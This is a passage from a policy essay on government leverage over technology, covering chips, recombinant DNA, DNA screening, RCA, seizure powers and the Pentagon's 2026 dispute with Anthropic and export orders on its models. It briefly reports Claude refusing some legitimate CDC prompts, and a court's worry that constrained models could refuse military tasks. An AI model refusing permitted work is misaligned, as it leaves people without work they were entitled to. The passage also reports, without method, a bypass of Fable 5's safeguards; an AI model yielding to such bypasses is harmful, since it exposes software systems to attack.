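| 1966 | 148 | $5.05 | 53% | 78 |
| 1967 | 228 | $3.32 | 43% | 98 |
| 1968 | 312 | $2.33 | 37% | 115 |

Defence purchases of chips grew almost thirtyfold in six years, while their share of the market fell by nearly two-thirds. The early orders contributed to the decline in share by giving manufacturers the practice to make chips more cheaply. At a few dollars each, chips became attractive to computer makers.

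While the military was buying nearly all the chips, it could set the terms, because a firm that refused would have had almost nobody else to sell to. The military required demanding reliability tests. To avoid depending on one manufacturer, it also often insisted that a second company be able to make the same chip, which meant that the first had to share its design.

Some firms were wary of this dependence from the start. Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild, sold chips to the military but took few government research contracts, because he did not want officials to steer the company's research. In the mid-1960s Fairchild cut its prices sharply, at first below its costs, to win civilian customers.

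By the late 1970s the military was buying only around a tenth of American chips, and the best commercial designs were reaching its weapons late or not at all. Its ordinary orders no longer got enough attention from chip companies, as they once had, so in 1980 the Pentagon started a programme called Very High Speed Integrated Circuits, which spent about $1 billion over the decade to get companies to develop chips for military use. In 1994 William Perry, the defence secretary, told the services to use commercial specifications wherever they could instead of writing their own. This was partly a sensible way to save money, since commercial chips were by then good enough for most military uses, but it also meant that the Pentagon was adopting the standards of an industry for which it had once set them.

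Military buying gave the United States better chips sooner, but it did little to keep them from anyone else. The government used export licences to restrict access.

### The 1976 rules on recombinant DNA

The government was a minor customer in biotechnology but the main source of research money. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms, for example by inserting a virus's gene into a bacterium. Some of them worried that a modified microbe might escape and cause disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford called for a pause in certain experiments, and the next year participants at a meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions. The National Institutes of Health turned these into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

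The guidelines sorted experiments by risk and matched them to four levels of containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed building with filtered air. They also required some experiments to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and they banned a few experiments. Each university had to set up a committee to check its researchers' work.

NIH is mainly a funding agency, so its chief sanction was to withdraw money. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without the approval NIH's rules required. NIH took away some of Cline's funding, and he resigned as head of a division. Losing NIH money was a serious penalty for an academic biologist with few other sources of funding.

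The threat of losing federal grants did not matter to a company that had never taken one. In 1977 and 1978 Congress considered several bills to extend the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant DNA research to everyone, but passed none of them. Many companies followed the guidelines anyway. They wanted to avoid a stricter law, and local governments were starting to act on their own. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city in 1977. The companies had also hired many of their scientists from university laboratories that already followed the guidelines. In 1980 NIH set up a formal scheme that let companies submit their plans for review without exposing trade secrets.

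The race to make human insulin in bacteria showed the difference between grant holders and companies. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to work with the human gene took its experiment to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research site. Its rivals, the new Californian company Genentech and its partners, won the race without breaking the rules. They built the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines treated much more leniently.

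Voluntary compliance worked well here, though the test was fairly easy. The feared accidents did not happen, and NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978, so companies were promising to obey rules that became easier to follow each year. Outsiders also had no good way to check what companies did in private.

### Screening orders for synthetic genes

Researchers now seldom build genes themselves. They send a sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. A careful supplier compares each order with a database of sequences from dangerous microbes and toxins. If there is a match, a specialist looks at the order and checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

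Screening costs money and delays orders, so suppliers that screen can lose business to those that do not. In 2009 several large companies formed a group and agreed to screen, and in 2010 the government published voluntary guidance. The group's members have about 80 per cent of the world's capacity, by its own estimate, but nobody could require the remaining companies to take part.

In April 2024 the White House's science office issued a framework that used federal research money to put more pressure on suppliers of synthetic DNA. Anyone buying the DNA with that money would have to use a supplier that declared it was screening its orders and customers. The requirement was due to take effect in April 2025.

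The rule bound buyers in order to change how suppliers behaved. Scientists with federal grants are unlikely to be the people officials worry about, but they are a large part of the market. A company that wanted their business would have to set up a screening system, which it could then apply to every other customer.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that gave the science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The order was in some ways tougher than the framework. It called for screening that the government could verify, and an institution that broke the new terms could lose its life-science funding for up to five years. But the deadline passed in August 2025 without a replacement, which left laboratories unsure what they had to do and weakened the threat to withhold funding.

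After notifying the FBI, researchers at MIT tested several dozen suppliers by placing orders that screening should have stopped. Most of the suppliers filled the orders, including some that had promised to screen. A rule that accepts a supplier's own declaration without verification would not have shown whether its screening worked.

Funding conditions also cannot stop a private buyer from choosing a supplier that does not screen. In 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar proposed the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen regardless of who the customer is. The bill would regulate sellers directly instead of influencing buyers through funding. Congress had declined to impose direct regulation on recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

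### The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic

In 2026, a dispute over two contract terms between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the AI company that sells the model Claude, became the most important modern test of a government's leverage as a buyer. Both sides accept most of the history set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months, gave it a Top Secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

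Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing wider use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

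The Pentagon argued that Congress and the courts set the limits on military action, and that a supplier should not add its own. Officials feared that Anthropic would in effect hold a veto over operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said that Anthropic had proposed that officials call it when they needed an exception, which would be unworkable in an emergency.

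Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company did not object to particular operations and accepted that the Pentagon made military decisions. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control. It also argued that AI could enable surveillance that existing law had not anticipated, so a promise to obey the law gave too little protection. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

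At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners, or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

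Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

### The "supply chain risk" designation

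The Pentagon made two separate designations, each under a different law, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, as the company explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026).

The older provision, section 3252 of the federal code on the armed forces, comes from a defence act that Congress passed in 2010. Lawmakers were worried about foreign components with hidden flaws. The section lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems if there is a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert them. The secretary must first find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and must tell Congress which of these measures officials considered.

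The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers much the same kinds of interference but refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. In urgent cases it lets an agency exclude a supplier before hearing the supplier's side.

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the military would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". He said the risk had risen because of Anthropic's contract demands, its questions about how the military had used Claude in one operation, and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

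Two days later, after Hegseth had signed the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. It makes more sense if the designation was meant to pressure Anthropic or punish it for arguing in public.

### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public statements and had denied it a chance to respond before acting. Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, because the law covers covert sabotage and Anthropic had argued openly over a contract.

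The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Officials had not explained which milder measures they considered. The Pentagon's rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Government lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all business with the company.

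The appeals court in Washington that hears cases under the 2018 Act was more sympathetic to the Pentagon, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the second designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on 3 June.

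On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable to exclude a supplier that refused to allow these uses, and rejected the retaliation claim. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, having called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

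The difference in the statutes may explain part of the disagreement, but the judges also drew opposite conclusions about the government's motives from largely the same events. They disagreed about the technical risk too. Anthropic gave Judge Lin unrebutted evidence that the company cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, so it could not disable one in the middle of a battle. The Pentagon and its contractors also test each new version before using it.

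It does not fully answer Katsas's worry, because a company can train a model to refuse requests before delivering it. Something similar happened in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the military used a different version. A buyer could reasonably want to avoid that risk. But government lawyers accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model, so the technical concern alone does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

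Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own procurement under the 2018 Act, but Lin's ruling stopped the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

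The trade association CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals ruling allows more kinds of conduct to count as a supply chain risk, which creates more uncertainty for other contractors. A company that disagrees with the Pentagon during negotiations could now face consequences worse than losing the contract.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

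The $200 million agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year. In February 2026 Anthropic said its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year, so the agreement made up less than 1 per cent of it. If the Pentagon had only ended the agreement and hired another supplier, Anthropic would have lost little income.

The designation and the order to contractors put much more of Anthropic's revenue at risk than the agreement was worth. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least twenty times the yearly value of the agreement. Large companies often sell to the Pentagon as well as to other customers, and many of them use Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask about the consequences. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work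 with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

Anthropic's actual losses are uncertain. Reuters reports that the company claims the designation has cost it billions, but Anthropic had an interest in showing the court a large loss, and Lin's injunction prevented much of the damage from late March. The government also narrowed its position in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, Justice Department lawyers said that military contractors could still use Claude for other work, and could even use it under a general licence to write software for a military system unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

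That concession removed most of the pressure that Hegseth's announcement had created. By then, contractors had spent weeks working out whether they had to drop Claude, and some had begun to replace it. This shows that a vague threat from a large customer can change behaviour before anyone establishes whether it is lawful.

### The limits of refusing to buy

Refusing to buy from Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to keep a product it distrusted out of its systems and give the business to companies that accepted its terms. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break. Hegseth's January order may also have a lasting effect on the industry, because any AI company that wants military work now has to start negotiations from "any lawful use". Some firms will want that work for reasons other than revenue, such as prestige, security clearances or a wish to help.

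The Pentagon's refusal to buy from Anthropic did not change the company's two restrictions or give the Pentagon any say over what Anthropic developed next or whom else it served. In 1962 a chipmaker that lost its defence orders would have had no customers left, but Anthropic had plenty. The Pentagon could threaten serious harm only by targeting Anthropic's business with those other customers. Doing so meant acting as a regulator, which required legal authority that the Pentagon lacked for the broadest part of its threat.

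This also limits how far procurement can make AI safer. A government could refuse to buy models that fail a safety test, much as the 2024 framework would have steered research money towards suppliers that screen their orders. This would work best when public money makes up a large part of a company's market and the requirement is cheap to meet. It would have less influence on a leading AI company that earned nearly all its money elsewhere and found the requirement expensive. In this dispute, the large buyer was pushing to remove restrictions that the supplier considered necessary for safety, so giving the buyer more leverage would not necessarily have led to more caution.

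Refusing to do business also hurts the buyer if the product is better than the alternatives. Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity, less than six weeks after Trump had said the government would never do business with the company again. Ten days later Amodei was discussing the model with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

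## Government takeover of radio and the limits of seizure

A government that cannot get what it wants as a customer can try to take ownership. In early radio, the US Navy seized stations, bought others and asked Congress for a permanent monopoly. When Congress refused, naval officers helped create a private monopoly under American control.

### A British company on American soil

Radio began as wireless telegraphy, which sent Morse code between ships and the shore and later across oceans. By 1912 the only important company running such a service in the United States was the Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America, a subsidiary of the British Marconi company, according to *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963). The Navy had disliked the company from the start. In 1899 American Marconi offered the Navy equipment only on lease, and its standard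 terms forbade communication with stations that used other makers' sets.

Naval officers also feared that Britain, which already dominated undersea telegraph cables, would dominate radio. How much control Britain had over American Marconi is disputed. The company could not show that Americans owned more than half its stock, but Aitken (1985), in *The Continuous Wave*, thinks its managers may have been largely independent by 1917.

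The U.S. Radio Act of 1912 required every station to have a federal licence and let the president close or take over stations in wartime, "upon just compensation to the owners". But the Act gave officials little power to refuse a licence. When the Commerce Department wanted to deny one to a German-controlled station at Sayville, New York, the attorney general said it could not turn away a qualified applicant. In 1915 the department found a pretext by treating the station's more powerful new transmitter as a new station. The Navy then ran the station and took in almost $1 million in 1916.

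### Seizure, purchase and defeat in Congress

Josephus Daniels, the Navy secretary, wanted the government to own radio permanently. In a letter of 30 March 1917, *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson*, he asked for wartime control of private stations and for money to buy many of them. A week later the United States entered the First World War, and Wilson used the 1912 Act to issue *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917), ordering the Navy to take over the stations it needed and allowing it to close the rest. The Navy closed 28 of 67 private coastal stations and absorbed the others.

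The Navy then began buying what it had seized. In May 1918 it paid $1.6 million for the stations and patents of the Federal Telegraph Company, a Californian maker of long-distance transmitters. The Navy could already use the patents, but it bought them to keep them from Marconi, which had been negotiating for them. Aitken doubts that the deal was as urgent as officials thought, because San Francisco newspapers had been reporting Marconi's interest for months. About $480,000 of this went as a commission to a company that Federal's president secretly controlled. The Navy gave the patents back a few years later, keeping only a licence to use them.

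In November 1918, after the fighting had ended, the Navy bought 45 coastal stations and the equipment on 330 ships from American Marconi for $1.45 million. Congress had not authorised the purchase, and Daniels later faced threats of impeachment over it. He had hoped Congress would accept a monopoly that already existed. Instead, one congressman accused him of using public money to do what a House committee had refused to approve. Private companies and many amateurs opposed the plan, and the Republicans had just won control of the next Congress. On 16 January 1919 the committee voted unanimously to shelve Daniels's bill.

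That July, Wilson agreed to return the remaining stations to their owners on 1 March 1920. Seizure had worked during the war, but it could not by itself keep American Marconi's most powerful stations from British control afterwards.

### The alternator and the creation of RCA

One of those stations, in New Jersey, had an Alexanderson alternator, a General Electric (GE) machine that produced radio waves strong and steady enough to cross the Atlantic reliably. In early 1919 Marconi offered just over $3 million for 24 alternators and the exclusive right to use them. GE had spent more than $1 million developing the alternator and had no other likely customer.

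Two naval officers, Admiral William Bullard and Commander Stanford Hooper, met GE's directors in New York on 7 and 8 April and appealed to their patriotism in asking them not to sell. Bullard also told Owen Young, one of the directors, in confidence that President Wilson wanted to prevent British domination of radio. Wilson's doctor later testified that he had been asked to pass on such a message, though Aitken notes that neither man's diary mentions it. The directors broke off the talks with Marconi.

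That left GE without a buyer, so it agreed to start its own radio company. The Navy's draft agreement promised to ask Congress for a legal monopoly in long-distance radio, but Daniels would not sign until he had consulted colleagues in the cabinet and Congress. GE went ahead without him. It bought out the British shareholders in American Marconi, who feared that Congress might ban foreign-owned stations, and founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October 1919.

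RCA took over American Marconi's stations, patents and staff. Its directors and officers had to be American citizens, and foreigners could vote no more than 20 per cent of its shares. The government owned no part of RCA. At the company's invitation, though, Wilson approved Bullard as the government's representative at board meetings, and Bullard attended 29 of the first 32.

The new company still could not make a complete modern radio. In 1916 a court had ruled that two companies held conflicting rights to the three-element vacuum tube, which amplified weak signals, so neither could make it without the other's consent. During the war, the Navy avoided this problem by accepting liability for its suppliers. In January 1920, as Howeth describes, it urged GE and the telephone company AT&T to reach an agreement, partly because ships without good tubes were less able to call for help. GE and AT&T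 agreed that July to share their patents. Westinghouse joined in 1921, when GE took 60 per cent of the manufacturing for RCA and Westinghouse 40 per cent.

### The monopoly turns on the Navy

The Navy had expected RCA to license its patents to any reputable manufacturer. Instead, RCA refused to sell vacuum tubes to rival ship-radio companies, or to shipowners who did not take its equipment or maintenance service. It also declined the Navy's terms for using more than 140 government patents, because those terms would have required RCA to share its own patents.

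Hooper, who had done more than anyone to create RCA, complained to Young in January 1921 that RCA's staff were trying to dictate to the Navy. By December he was telling an American diplomat that monopoly was "a very bad thing". Young answered the Navy's criticism by pointing out that several departments were giving him conflicting instructions. Howeth traces the decline of the Navy's influence to Daniels's refusal to back his officers in 1919. Bullard could put the government's view to the board, but the Navy had no shares or signed agreement that would let it enforce that view.

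Then radio became a consumer product. Americans bought 100,000 receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923. RCA could not meet the demand, but it sued other manufacturers over its patents. The resulting anger led the House to ask for an inquiry, and the Federal Trade Commission found that RCA had a virtual monopoly, as Time's *A Radio Monopoly?* reported.

### Licensing breaks down

Broadcasting also overwhelmed the 1912 licensing law, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Nat. Broadcasting Co. v. U. S.* (1943). By November 1925, almost 600 stations were broadcasting on 96 channels, and another 175 applicants were waiting. The Commerce Department had been assigning each station a frequency and limiting its power and hours. In April 1926 a court in Illinois held that the department had no authority to do this, and in July the acting attorney general agreed. The department gave up and asked stations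 to regulate themselves.

Almost 200 new stations went on the air in the next seven months. Stations changed frequency and increased their power as they liked, and drowned each other out. Congress responded with the Radio Act of February 1927, which created the Federal Radio Commission. The commission could refuse licences, set their conditions and decline to renew them. A licence let a company use a channel for a limited time without owning it. The Act barred companies with more than 20 per cent foreign ownership, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. It also allowed the commission to refuse companies guilty of monopoly. The commission's first chairman was Bullard.

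The Act therefore gave the government some of what it had sought through RCA, including a limit on foreign control, without requiring it to own stations or rely on one favoured company. Unlike most controls on private technology, the Act also gave broadcasters a reason to want the rules enforced, because they got a clear channel if they followed them.

### The antitrust case

The Justice Department sued RCA and its partners in 1930 and settled with them on 21 November 1932, just before trial. The consent decree, which the federal district court in Delaware issued in *United States v. Radio Corporation of America* (1932), made no finding of guilt. GE and Westinghouse had to withdraw their people from RCA's board, most of them within ten days, and to give up about half their RCA shares within three months and nearly all the rest within three years. None of the companies could treat the patent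 licences they had exchanged as exclusive.

RCA survived as an independent American company, so the Navy achieved its main aim of ending British ownership of radio stations in the United States, and the change lasted. The attempt to deny Britain the technology mattered less, because Marconi's station at Carnarvon in Wales was running two Alexanderson alternators by the early 1920s and vacuum-tube transmitters soon made the alternators obsolete.

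Rival manufacturers and the public bore much of the cost. Howeth, a retired naval officer, thinks RCA's tactics cost its shareholders and the public millions of dollars, mostly to the benefit of patent lawyers. But without the pool, nobody could legally have made a complete set. By the end of the 1920s, according to Time, RCA was licensing the patents for a royalty to 34 receiver makers and 14 tube makers. The harm came from letting one company decide who could have a licence, with no binding duty to grant one on fair terms.

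### Truman and the steel mills

Wilson could seize radio stations because Congress had passed a law allowing it five years earlier. President Truman had no such law to rely on when he ordered the Commerce Department to take over most of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952. Steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman argued that losing production would endanger troops in Korea.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three on 2 June that the seizure was unlawful. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to stop strikes and had decided against it. The government returned the mills, and the strike lasted about seven weeks.

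Courts now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. By that standard, the president's power was strongest in the radio takeover of 1917 and weakest in the steel seizure.

The ruling left room for seizures that Congress has authorised. The president can still take over radio stations in a war or national emergency, under a successor to the 1912 clause. Another statute allows the government to seize a plant whose owner refuses certain compulsory military orders. The Constitution requires fair compensation in every case, so seizing a valuable company is expensive.

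### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. The Act originally let the government requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. The government can still use the Act to have its own orders filled first and to demand information, though most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

Suppose a factory has promised its next thousand circuit boards to a carmaker. If the Pentagon places a "rated" order for 400 of them, the factory must generally accept it and deliver those 400 first, even if that delays the carmaker's order. The Defense Production Act protects the factory from liability for the delay. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year, mostly without dispute.

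The power works best on products a company already sells. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may refuse an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale. If the Pentagon had carried out its 2026 threat to use the Act against Anthropic, the central question for a court could have been whether Claude without its contractual restrictions was the same product on unacceptable terms or a product the company had never offered.

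Demanding information from a private company is more intrusive than buying from it. The Commerce Department has long used its power to do so under the Defense Production Act to survey industries that supply the military. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used this power to require companies training the largest AI models to report on their training, security and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Fischer and colleagues had written in 2021 that it was hard to imagine how the government would apply the Act to AI, beyond giving priority to specialised chips, so they had not foreseen how soon officials would use its reporting power.

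### Intel and government shareholding

A government can also buy part of a company with the owners' consent. In August 2025 the US government agreed to take just under 10 per cent of Intel, the largest American maker of processors, for $8.9 billion. Congress had approved the money as subsidies for chip factories and secure military chips, but the government had not yet paid it. In return for the money, the government received 433 million shares at $20.47 each, below the market price.

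On paper the government gained little control. It has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received the right to buy another 5 per cent at $20 a share, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of its chip-making business. That makes it more expensive for Intel to sell the factories, the part of the company that Washington most wants to keep. RCA, by contrast, had a government representative in the boardroom but no government shareholding.

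R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, opposes any such stake. It was responding to proposals for the government to own part of the leading AI companies, and argues that even a minority holding lets politicians override commercial judgement. It gives three main European examples:

- **Deutsche Telekom:** Germany kept a large stake after privatising the company in 1996. R Street says that state backing helped it to protect its old copper network instead of building faster broadband.
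- **Airbus:** Production of the A380 airliner fell more than two years behind in 2006. The French and German leaders then bargained over which country's factories would lose jobs.
- **Renault:** A new French law gave long-term shareholders, including the state, double voting rights. In 2015 Renault's board asked shareholders to keep the existing rule of one vote per share. France spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily from 15 to almost 20 per cent, which let it block the proposal.

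R Street also points to US Steel, where the government holds a "golden share" that lets it veto certain decisions. The Trump administration used its position to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

The Renault and US Steel cases are good evidence that governments use the rights they hold, often to protect jobs. The evidence that state ownership causes stagnation is weaker. R Street contrasts German broadband with Scandinavia's, but Norway owns most of Telenor, its main telephone company, and Sweden is Telia's largest shareholder. R Street concedes that Airbus became a serious competitor to Boeing.

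The case for a government stake is strongest when a company produces something the country needs but private investors will not fully pay for. A domestic source of advanced chips would be valuable to the United States in a war over Taiwan, where most such chips are made, but Intel's shareholders cannot charge for that insurance. The government can use regulation to stop Intel from selling a factory to a foreign buyer, but not to make investors finance one that loses money. If taxpayers cover the gap, shares give them part of any later profit, which a grant does not.

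Britain set an older precedent in 1914, when its government bought a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, later BP, to secure fuel for the Royal Navy. The government appointed two directors with a veto, but promised to use the veto only on matters such as naval supply and foreign policy, and left ordinary business to the managers. The navy got its oil, and the government's shares proved very profitable.

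A narrow agreement of this kind answers much of R Street's objection, if the government keeps to it. But the government still has a conflict of interest when it regulates a company it partly owns. The Justice Department could pursue RCA without reducing the value of any public shareholding. With Intel, an antitrust case or a tougher export rule could cost the Treasury money, and a contract or tariff that favoured Intel over its competitors could earn it some.

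## Control over the release of frontier AI models

A government can influence when a company releases a product without owning any of the company. Officials have begun to do this with frontier AI models, which are at or near the most capable in existence. No American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing such a model, but in June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models three days after their launch, and OpenAI limited the release of another at officials' request.

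### The executive order of 2 June 2026

An early draft of President Trump's order on advanced AI asked developers to give the government 90 days' access to a model before publication. The White House dropped that draft after companies complained of overregulation, as Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports. Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. Under the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a new model goes through four steps:

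1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on crosses the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, whether to designate it a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
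4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The partners might include banks or power companies that want to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. The 30-day period comes before these partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The agencies had until 1 August to develop the tests, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

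Developers take part only if they choose to. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for releasing them. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that officials therefore gained no authority to approve or block a launch. However, a closing clause preserves whatever authority the law already gives each department. The Commerce Department used its existing broad powers over exports ten days later.

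Because the tests are secret, a developer cannot easily aim just below the threshold, as Nvidia did with its chips. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that officials may be able to widen or narrow the review without telling the public. The tests also cover only cybersecurity, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would escape designation if its cyber abilities were modest.

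### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and blocked risky requests in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

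At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its main passage. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to make either model available outside the United States or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed. The order covered customers abroad, Anthropic's own foreign employees and people such as a Canadian on a work visa in Chicago.

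Anthropic could not apply the order only to foreigners, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

Americans thus lost access to a product because of an order about foreigners, much as the encryption rules of the 1990s had left some Americans with weaker software. Many companies had connected the models to their own software. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised these companies to find every tool that might pass a foreign employee's request to a controlled model, because passing it on could count as a deemed export.

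The government could get the models withdrawn within hours because customers used them over the internet and had no copies. Customs investigators could not have withdrawn the encryption program PGP in the same way, because copies were already on computers around the world.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military's intelligence services might use, but did not explain the specific danger. Most of what the public knows comes from Anthropic and press reports. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the finding reached senior officials. According to the reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the fear was that outsiders could use the model's full ability to find unknown software flaws and write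 code to exploit them.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the evidence and complained that officials had described the problem only verbally. It considered the bypass narrow and the software flaws involved minor. Its later tests found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If so, the order withheld very little from a foreign attacker, who could have used one of those models instead.

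Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, since it had filed confidentially to go public and its valuation had passed $900 billion. But it named the models it had tested, so others could check the comparison. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

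The best argument for the order is that officials could not wait for proof of harm. Anthropic itself thought that someone would probably eventually find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. If criminals or a foreign intelligence service found it first, withdrawing the model would not undo the attacks they had already carried out. An official who heard of a partial bypass on 12 June could not be sure how much it unlocked.

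That argument justifies a short pause better than an open-ended licence requirement. The letter did not specify what Anthropic had to fix, and the government left rival models with similar abilities on sale. Anthropic argued that "a narrow potential jailbreak" should not lead to the recall of a model available to hundreds of millions of people. Every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses, so in Anthropic's view, applying the same standard to all developers would stop nearly all new releases.

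Part of the trouble was that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The proposal scores a bypass on four things:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
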